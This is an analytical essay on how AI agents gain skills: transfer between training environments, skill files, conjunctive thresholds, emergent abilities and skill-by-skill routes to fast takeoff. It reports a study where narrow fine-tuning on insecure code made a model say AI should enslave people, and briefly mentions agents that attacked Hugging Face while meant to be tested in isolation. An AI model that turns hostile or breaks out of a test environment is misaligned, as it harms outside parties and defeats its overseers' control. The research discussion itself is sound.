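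They offer this only as an illustration, and the tests' maximum scores account for part of the fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 points on the maths contest, where a perfect score is only 2.50 above the average. A perfect score on the puzzles is 1.57 above. A model that got everything right on both tests would have an index of about 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond what the tests can measure. Tests with a maximum score therefore tend to make strong models look more even than they are.

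The remaining gaps are harder to describe. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post from November 2026, finds that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities are no longer a matter of simple errors or made-up facts, but that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The model was asked to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service for equipment sales representatives and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce its first issues. This is far beyond what agents could do in 2025, when Anthropic let Claude run a small shop and it sold metal cubes at a loss. But only customers can show whether the new business is any good, which illustrates Toner's point about checking.

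### Counting the competences still missing

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, turned the list of missing skills into a forecast when they spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025. Their argument went as follows:

1. In about ten years, AI gained roughly three big competences: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning about maths and code.
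2. Over the same period, the computing power used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so each competence took about three years and three orders of magnitude.
3. AI still lacked perhaps three more before it could do all remote work: staying coherent over long periods, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and text together as people do.
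4. The world can afford only three or four more orders of magnitude before computing takes up a sizeable share of its output.

At the past rate, AI would need about nine more orders of magnitude of compute to gain three more skills. Erdil therefore expected AI that could do literally everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner.

Patel objected that turning a language model into a chatbot had taken only about 1% more computing power, and that reasoning had also taken a small fraction of the total. He suggested that agency might be another small addition to a model that already knows most of what it needs. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. In 2015 it would have required computing power, data and engineering that nobody had, and agency might need similar groundwork. Patel thought that the groundwork now existed. Erdil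 answered that AlphaZero had also once looked like a foundation for general ability, but attempts to extend it to maths hadn't worked very well.

The count depends on how finely we divide skills. Counting coding and maths separately, or treating coherence and autonomy as one skill, would give a different date. The count also assumes that skills arrive one after another, but the table of OpenAI's scores shows planning, memory and tool use all improving from one model to the next.

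Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish an arbitrary new video game it had never seen, with no online tutorials and no earlier version that people had discussed. At the time, Claude could explain how to play *Pokémon Red* but still get stuck in one cave for 48 hours. OpenAI reported that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The second result comes close to Besiroglu's test, but *Slay the Spire 2* is a sequel to a game that people had discussed online for years. ARC-AGI-3's games are new to the models, but they are small, with fixed rules and clear goals.

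## Whether training one agent skill improves others

Erdil and Besiroglu counted missing competences as though developers had to produce each one separately, which makes sense only if teaching an AI one skill does little for the others. Transfer is when training on some tasks improves a system at tasks it never trained on. Near transfer is to similar tasks, as when someone who can drive a car soon gets used to a van. Far transfer is to tasks that have little obvious in common with the training tasks, as if driving lessons improved someone's chess.

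Transfer can help settle what correlations between benchmarks couldn't. If it is weak, developers have to teach every skill. If training a few skills lifts most of the rest, the skills must depend on something shared. The truth may lie in between, so it helps to have a measure:

transfer ratio = gain on an untrained task / gain on the trained task

A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carries over to the other skill, 0 means none of it does, and a negative ratio means the training made the other skill worse. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a point on an easy test isn't worth the same as a point on a hard one.

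*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes two routes to general AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task, much as engineers had to find separate ways of using electricity for lighting, heating and transport. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can understand new tasks with little or no task-specific training by generalising from earlier experience. Ngo thought that some jobs, such as a chief executive's, would need the second approach because nobody can collect millions of examples to train on.

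Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and larger sizes. They improved only about a third to a half as much on these as on the practised rectangles. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled many studies of chess, music and memory training. People got better at similar tasks, but the benefit to distant abilities such as maths shrank to about zero when the comparison group was also given an activity.

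Weak transfer between practised skills is compatible with a strong learning ability that every skill draws on. Someone who takes up chess doesn't get better at bookkeeping, but could still learn bookkeeping in a few months. The experiments on AI agents mostly measure what a model can do straight after training, which leaves open how quickly it would learn the next skill.

### How developers train agents

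Since 2025 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments. An environment is a simulated workplace with a task, some tools and an automatic check on the result, and specialist companies build them for AI laboratories. Three researchers at one such company, Surge AI, describe the method in detail: Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. In most of their tasks, the agent receives a real software project and a request to change it. Hidden tests then determine its reward:

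reward = share of requested checks passed × (1 if existing features still work, otherwise 0)

An agent that passes 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature scores 0. The agent attempts each task eight times, and training makes it more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored above average. Partial credit helps because an agent with a 10% chance of complete success fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. Without partial credit, those attempts would all score 0, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

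According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from training after the base model was complete, and it matters a great deal how much training in one environment improves performance in others.

### What carries over from one task to another

In the least encouraging experiment, training a model in one environment didn't improve its performance in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in one of four text-based environments at a time and then tested it in all four. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed.

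| Training environment | Household tasks | Online shopping | Box-pushing puzzle | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household tasks | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Online shopping | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Box-pushing puzzle | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory tasks | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The model improved a lot at whatever it practised, but all twelve of its scores in environments it had not practised fell, by a little over four points on average. The largest fall was in the laboratory score, which dropped from 18.0 to 10.0 after household training, a transfer ratio of −0.13. These two environments are the most alike, since both involve finding objects and using them.

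Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model read during training, so that it had to pick out what mattered. After shopping practice with these details, the model scored 25.8 on household tasks, the only one of nine such scores to end higher than it was before any practice.

Skills transfer much better between coding tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on all six outside coding tests. It went from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on one version of Terminal-Bench with a harness it hadn't used in training. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects could take an expert up to 400 hours, it completed five of 20 projects, up from one, although none of its training tasks were nearly as long. The ability to repair errors also seems to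 carry over between harnesses. In *ReTerm* (2026), a small model trained to recover from mistakes at a command line did better with all four harnesses tested.

The best evidence of far transfer also comes from Surge AI. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web searches, but no software engineering. The model's score on new office tasks of the same kind rose from 10.0% to 27.5%, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The transfer ratio was about a third, similar to what Thorndike and Woodworth found for rectangles, although the tasks here were much less alike.

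The result needs to be replicated. The researchers trained the model once and gave no confidence intervals, and their employer benefits if people believe that environments have broad effects. The model also gained 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2, but that amounts to only two or three tasks. Before the reinforcement learning, it had imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have picked up some of that model's way of working.

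Other results fall between these extremes. In the training recipe described in *Rufus-Air* (2026), practice as a coding agent raised a model's score on short programming problems by 2.28 points but barely changed its scores for following instructions and competition maths. The gain on the main software engineering test was only 2.2 points, however, so there was little improvement to transfer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports strong transfer among maths, code and science and almost none to abstract logic. It attributes the difference to pretraining, in which models read far more about the first three.

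Liu's model was small and trained in one environment, whereas the office-trained model was much larger and trained on 27 kinds of work. The variety may have pushed the larger model towards general methods, since a trick that works with one spreadsheet program is little use across 27 kinds of work. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether variety or size mattered more.

### Habits and know-how

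The office tasks can't have taught the model about software, so something else must explain its gain on coding. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, think the model got better at choosing the right immediate goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, remembering the larger goal, and checking its work. In one office task, the original model calculated a shop's conversion rates by dividing clicks by page views, and got rates above 100%. The trained model worked out that clicks came first and divided page views by clicks. On the coding test, the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as the original.

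These habits closely resemble the parts of agency described earlier. If they transfer this well, agency may still be a bundle of skills, but a small one whose parts are useful almost everywhere. Ritchie and colleagues only hypothesize that the long office tasks caused the change.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, similarly propose that a model learns individual skills, such as installing a package, in pretraining and by imitation, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches it when to use them. When they tried to predict whether an attempt would succeed, the agent's habits, such as looking around before acting, scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The individual skills it used scored only about 0.55. This is a correlation, and an attempt that is going well may give the agent more chances to behave sensibly.

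They also discarded over 70% of a large collection of environments, mostly because of faults such as weak checks, and models improved more when trained on the rest than on the full set. If every skill needed its own environment, removing so many should have reduced the gains. But removing faulty environments also improves training, which could hide that reduction.

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming sign of shared structure. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original model never did. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to teach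 a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant it was, rather than about code.

OpenAI researchers later found that an internal pattern, which they associated with a "toxic persona", helped produce this behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. Narrow training can therefore change behaviour in many fields by acting on something those fields share.

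However, this is weak evidence about competence. GPT-4o could already write a villain's lines, and the training made it more likely to do so without being asked. Habits like checking one's work may spread for a similar reason, because a model trained on millions of accounts of careful work can already imitate it. It would be much more surprising if a few thousand examples of insecure code had made the model better at chemistry.

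### Skill files

Developers can also give an agent know-how without training it. A skill file is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that the agent opens when a task calls for it. By April 2026, public collections held about two million of them, a literal example of know-how accumulating piece by piece.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without files that experts had chosen for each task. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On one task, detecting intrusions in a computer network, the rate rose from zero to 81.5%. The files helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and much less in software engineering (11.6), probably because models already know more about software. They lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, often by prescribing an elaborate procedure where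 a simple one would have worked.

To test whether ability accumulates this way, researchers would have to add files one at a time and track the scores. Li and colleagues instead compared different tasks with different numbers of files. Tasks with one file gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Too many instructions may get in the way, but the tasks that need four or more files may just be harder. Combining results from several papers doesn't help much either. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the tasks in SkillsBench have changed between versions, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

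Each file also came with a task it suited, which rules out measuring transfer. In practice, agents have to choose from whatever files are installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a way to test this, using research tasks in materials science and biology.

Li and colleagues also asked three agents to write their own files before starting work. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no files. Some never opened the files they had written, and some followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. An agent that could reliably write useful files for itself would be acquiring skills without a developer's help, which is close to the learning ability that opponents of the skill-by-skill view have in mind.

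### The argument over teaching skills in advance

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that the trade in environments is itself evidence of weak generalisation:

1. AI companies pay for environments that teach particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
2. People don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use, because they can learn on the job.
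3. If models were about to learn on the job too, teaching them these skills in advance would be pointless.
4. So the companies must expect models to keep generalising poorly, and human-level AI isn't imminent.

Patel illustrates this with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Most jobs are full of such tasks, which change from day to day.

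One reply is that companies need only teach AI enough skills to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then solve the problem of learning. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve it. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills, so the companies must have other reasons for teaching them.

Another reply is that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy learn it. Patel accepts this for common tools like browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. His concession weakens the third step of his argument, since a company might buy a browser environment even if its models could learn on the job. Strong transfer would also make environments more valuable, because each one would improve many other skills. The purchases therefore show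 that teaching skills directly is worthwhile, but very little about how much training one skill improves others.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, agree with Patel that skills learned in today's environments generalise poorly, but attribute this to narrow training. They expect reinforcement learning across thousands of varied environments to produce agents that pick up new tasks from a few examples, as GPT-3 did with language tasks. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments, so it would profit if they were right.

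Their view has some support from earlier research, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, in which generalisation improved with the number and variety of tasks rather than with the number of examples of each. But the comparison with language has a weakness. GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written on almost every subject, whereas somebody has to build each training environment. The problem Toner raised, checking success, is also worst for the kind of work Ngo thought would require generalisation.

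Patel also points out that nobody has published a trend for reinforcement learning as reliable as the one for pretraining. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to deliver a gain like that between two generations of GPT.

Patel thinks AI lacks a general ability to learn on the job, but he expects that ability to develop gradually. He thinks one company will make some progress, rivals will copy it within months, and human-level learning will take another five to ten years. He compares this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving.

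## How gradual skill gains can produce a sudden jump in task success

Patel expects AI to get better at learning on the job gradually, but steady progress in each skill can look sudden to someone who sees only finished work. Many jobs are conjunctive tasks, which succeed only if every part succeeds. An AI can improve at all the parts for a long time while almost never completing the whole task, and then, after a few more small gains, complete it most of the time. A sudden jump in a system's achievements therefore doesn't prove that it has gained a unifying ingredient.

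### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose an agent handles insurance claims in twenty steps, such as reading the form, checking the policy and calculating the payment, and one mistake spoils the claim. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then:

success on the whole claim = p^20

For each of four levels of reliability, the table gives the results and the longest chain of steps the agent would complete at least half the time.

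| Reliability at each step | Success on twenty steps | Longest chain with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 12% | 6 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 68 steps |

If reliability started at 0.80 and rose by one percentage point a month, the agent would complete 12% of claims after ten months and 82% after nineteen. A manager who looked only at completed claims might conclude that something special had happened in the last nine months, although reliability had risen at the same rate throughout.

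Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for the length of chain that an agent completes with probability *s*:

length ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising per-step reliability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to a score on single steps, but it makes the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate about ten times longer. The exponential growth that METR found in time horizons is therefore compatible with smaller and smaller gains in per-step reliability.

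### One weak part

Some parts of a real job are usually harder than others. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and an agent has a success rate of 0.99 on nine of them and 0.50 on the tenth. It completes the job 0.99^9 × 0.50, or 46%, of the time. Raising the tenth skill to 0.99 lifts this to 90%, whereas making the other nine perfect would lift it only to 50%.

The size of the jump a skill produces depends on when the agent learns it, so a large jump after the tenth skill is weak evidence that this skill is special. From outside, the tenth skill looks just like Yudkowsky's missing gear, but if the agent had learned it early, one of the others would have come last and produced the jump.

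Ethan Mollick describes a real case in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. For more than a year, models had been able to read a book and summarise it for a presentation, but they had to make the slides by writing computer code, which gave slightly dull results. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could draw a whole slide as one picture. Google's NotebookLM could now turn source documents into slide decks in almost any style, and Mollick thinks the same improvement opened up visual communication of all kinds. He borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weakness that holds back a whole system. His evidence comes from his own trials rather than measured success rates, and users couldn't yet edit the slides.

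A small remaining weakness can also mean that a job still needs people. Mollick cites a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable support, took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (thorough summaries of medical research). People would have needed about twelve working years. But the system couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so an expert still had to do the last part.

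When a model is weak at two skills that a task requires, improving one may do little. *STaD* (2026) reports that a small model solved 22% of problems on an arithmetic test when it was given help with one skill, and 44% when it was given help with two. The paper attributes such failures to interactions between skills. However, if the success rates for each skill simply multiply, the overall rate would also double if the model had been getting the second skill right half the time.

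### Two kinds of threshold

A conjunctive threshold is a jump in task success that can be predicted from scores on the separate skills. Someone who had tested all ten skills would have expected 46% success on the job, and 90% once the tenth skill improved. At an integration threshold, success would exceed what those scores predict. If the ten scores stayed the same and success still rose from 46% to 90%, something other than those skills must have changed, such as how the system combined them.

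Either jump would surprise a customer who had never tested the component skills. Predicting when an agent will be good enough at every part of a job to succeed also requires a complete list of those parts, and nobody has one for an unfamiliar job. If a tester leaves out a skill that the agent then learns, the resulting jump will look as though the agent learned to combine skills it already had.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

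Researchers have debated a similar question under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer. As a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks much more abrupt.

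"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3 on arithmetic. Counting the errors in each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, turned the jump in performance into a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

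"Mirage" is a slightly misleading word for this. A customer can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so the jump in usable answers is real. But scores for single digits would have predicted it, because a sum is right only when every digit is right. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. The 2023 paper is more cautious. It acknowledges that LLMs may have some genuinely emergent abilities, and that its assumption of independent errors is false.

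Later researchers found that some jumps remain even with better scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by training loss instead of size and found that abilities appeared once the loss reached a threshold, even with continuous scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside networks during single training runs.

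Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small network to add three-digit numbers, and one of the hidden jumps they found came when it learned to carry. They couldn't find this jump from the loss on each example alone.

But carrying is one skill that helps with one kind of problem, while an integration threshold would affect most tasks at once. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes something a little closer to such a threshold, in which several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly together. But those measures describe the model's writing, not how many tasks it can do.

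Chance can also make progress look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many small networks on addition with different random seeds. At many sizes, some networks learned to handle longer sums than they had practised and others didn't, with few in between. Someone who trained one network of each size could see either a smooth rise or a leap, depending on luck. Companies train very few models at the largest size, so luck might also explain some leaps between generations.

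### Small blue triangles

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed a threshold form during training, where a model succeeds at a task only once it has all the skills the task requires. They trained an image generator on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They left some combinations out of the training data, including small blue triangles, and tested whether the model could still produce them.

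In an experiment by Okawa and colleagues, a model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but it kept drawing things in red. Around the fortieth pass, it suddenly began to make small blue triangles. Progress looked smooth when the team averaged the model's scores for shape, size and colour, but sudden when they multiplied the scores, because the low colour score had kept the product low.

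They explain this with a simple model. If a system has probability *p* of learning each of *n* abilities in any round of training, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned them all after *t* rounds is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If *p*, the chance of learning a given ability in each round, is 0.1, the system has a 65% chance of having learned any one ability after ten rounds, but only a 1% chance of having learned all ten abilities in a set. After thirty rounds, the chances are 96% and 65%.

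The experiment doesn't fit the formula neatly, because the model's colour skill wasn't fully separate from shape and size. The model could already make other new combinations in blue around the twentieth pass, so a test of colour on those would have predicted success with small blue triangles much too early. Okawa and colleagues also warn that results from such simple data may not carry over to large models, although they found a partly similar pattern with photographs of faces.

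### Parts that work alone and fail together

Multiplying scores can also predict far too much success. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes experiments that taught frozen language models small tasks by learning a short block of numbers for each task and placing it before the question. One block made a model shift a row of digits to the left, and another made it swap neighbouring digits. Most skills worked at least 90% of the time alone, so multiplying predicts that a pair of them would work at least 81% of the time. When a model had to apply two skills in a single step, average success was at most 7.6%. When it applied one, wrote down the result and then applied the other, success was between 88% and 100%.

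Blocks that reliably did the same operation weren't interchangeable. On one model, swapping one for another cut typical success on pairs from 98.0% to 12.7%.

Robots have a similar problem. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports that a robot succeeded in 27 of 35 attempts at moving to a place, 28 of 29 at picking something up and 6 of 6 at putting it on a surface. At those rates, a job that involved moving, picking up, moving again and putting down should work about 57% of the time. But the success rate on whole tasks was close to zero, probably because each skill left the robot in a position that the next had not been trained on. The test for success was also stricter for whole tasks, which may account for part of the gap.

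These failures suggest that there could be a kind of integration threshold. If an engineer found a way to make such skills compatible, success on the whole task could rise from almost nothing to 80% or more without any change in the separate scores. The jump would only reflect skills the system already had, but nobody could predict its date from those scores. Ordinary LLMs may have less to gain from such a fix, because they learn their skills together in one network, and even the separately learned blocks worked well with operations they had encountered in training.

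### When mistakes are not independent

Mistakes in real work tend to cluster. Suppose the agent's reliability at each step is 0.99 on the easy half of the insurance claims and 0.91 on the hard half. The average is still 0.95, but the agent completes 48% of claims instead of 36%, because more of its mistakes fall on claims it would have got wrong anyway.

In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they had been independent. This fits the example of the weak tenth skill better than the example of twenty equal steps, since an agent that lacks a skill will keep failing at tasks that need it. Some of the agreement may also come from running attempts together on the same equipment.

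Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is constant for every minute of human work a task represents. If so, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, but Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, agents fail the hard ones early, so the average risk across the remaining tasks falls even if the risk within each task is constant.

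One mistake can also lead to others. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers that they looked up in a list. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first number, but its accuracy on each turn declined, and within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. When the researchers planted errors in earlier answers, models made even more errors afterwards.

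Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. If every step were equally reliable, the success rate per step would have risen from below 0.84 to above 0.99. This fits poorly with the skill-by-skill view, because reasoning before answering is one change that could help with almost any long chain of steps.

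Agents can also repair their mistakes. If the claims agent gets 95% of steps right and fixes 80% of its errors, it ends up with 99% of steps right (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80) and completes 82% of claims instead of 36%.

Measured repair rates are much lower. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps, a rate that would raise the claims agent's success only to 44%. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Both of these percentages depend on Claude's reading of the records.

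Models don't necessarily get better at correcting their errors as they become more accurate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help, while a much more accurate model corrected 16.7%. The more accurate model's few remaining errors were probably harder to fix, but the result suggests developers may have to work on error correction separately.

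If the repair rate rose from 19% to 80%, the claims agent's success would rise from 44% to 82%, and agents doing other work of similar length and reliability would gain as much. Separate tests of repair would predict this jump, so it would be a conjunctive threshold. But better repair would also be a single addition that greatly improved success on most long tasks, which defenders of piecemeal accumulation say won't happen.

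## Why skill-by-skill progress can still lead to a fast takeoff

As the port software example showed, gaining skills one at a time doesn't have to be slow. Small steps can follow one another very quickly, especially if AI systems use the skills they already have to help gain new ones.

### How much speed gradualists allow

Christiano is the best-known advocate of a "slow" takeoff, but his slow takeoff would be faster than any economic change in history. In "Takeoff Speeds", he predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at the current rate of roughly 3% it takes more than 20 years. He calls this slow only in comparison with a takeoff so abrupt that no four-year doubling comes first.

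In a 2018 Overcoming Bias post about citations, Hanson agreed with most people who work on AI risk that things will move quickly once AI can replace nearly all human workers. Unlike them, he expects the change to spread across the world instead of starting in one system, because he doesn't think AI innovation comes in unusually large lumps. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he guessed that an economy run by ems (emulated human brains) might double about once a month.

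### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Many later writers pictured a single agent rewriting its own code. Drexler accepts that an explosion is possible but doesn't think it needs such an agent, because the separate AI services he describes could take over the tasks of AI research one by one, from writing benchmarks to designing chips.

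In a simple version of the loop, a coding service writes faster training software, which makes training cheaper. Developers can then afford a better chip-design service, and its chips make the next coding service cheaper to build. The services keep improving even though none of them modifies itself. Drexler thinks this process could produce a self-improving agent but does not require one.

He argues that if AI can take over any given set of human tasks, it can take over any of the tasks in AI research, and eventually all of them. He expects this feedback loop to tighten as AI takes on more of these tasks, and he sees no obvious limit to the pace. He also thinks that people who expect an intelligence explosion only after a self-improving agent appears have become complacent.

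He is less convincing about control. He argues that basic research needs little human intervention because it doesn't directly affect the world. But agents that do research need code, tools and computers, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a test in isolation.

A research note from METR (2026) finds that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement, while others require the feedback to make growth faster than exponential or to work with no human help. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a condition that suits the skill-by-skill view because no single improvement has to be large. Each system in a sequence must help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

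### An illustration with 1,000 skills

An invented example shows how small steps can speed up. Suppose general competence requires 1,000 skills, and people working alone add 50 a year, so they need 20 years. Now suppose that each skill the AI gains also lets it do a thousandth of the work of adding further skills, instantly and at no cost. If *s* is the share of the skills it has, people have to do only 1 − *s* of the work, so:

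skills added per year = 50 / (1 − s)

The rate starts at 50, reaches 100 when the AI has half the skills, and reaches 500 when it has nine tenths of them. Averaged over all 1,000 skills, people do half the work, so the total falls from 20 years to 10. The time it takes to reach any share is:

years = 20 × (s − s²/2)

Two variations make the example a little more realistic. In one, AI can learn to do only nine tenths of the work of adding skills, so the rate is 50/(1 − 0.9s). In the other, AI can learn to do all of it, but each skill takes slightly more work to add than the one before, and the last takes three times as much as the first. The table shows how many years it takes to add each quarter of the skills.

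| Skills | People alone | AI helps | AI helps, except with a tenth of the work | AI helps, but skills get harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Next 250 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Next 250 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Last 250 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 |

When AI helps with everything, the last 250 skills take about seven and a half months. Every skill counts equally, so this speed doesn't come from an integration threshold. Halfway through, one more skill raises the pace by only 0.2%.

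Each new skill raises the pace more near the end of the process. Once the AI has 990 skills, people do only a hundredth of the work, so the next skill raises the pace by 11%. Someone who began watching then might mistake that skill for a crucial missing part. If a tenth of the work always stays with people, the same skill raises the pace by 0.8%, and the last quarter takes about 13 months.

Copying makes the change more abrupt for everyone else, because an update can give every copy of a model a new skill. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A new skill could reach that many agents almost at once, as long as the company had enough computing power to run them.

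Tom Davidson built a much more detailed takeoff model in 2023. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives his estimate of the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5. The simple example takes 6.4 years to go from 20% to 100% of the skills. Davidson's model is faster partly because it also lets spending on chips and research grow.

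### What could slow the loop

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks. They found that if one task can't easily substitute for another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however good machines become at the rest. Amdahl's law is a similar principle in computing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a textbook example at Anthropic, where Claude writes so much code that the people who review it have become the constraint.

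The bottleneck may also be inside the technology. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the compute, cutting one's use a thousandfold roughly halves the total, and further cuts to it save almost nothing. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

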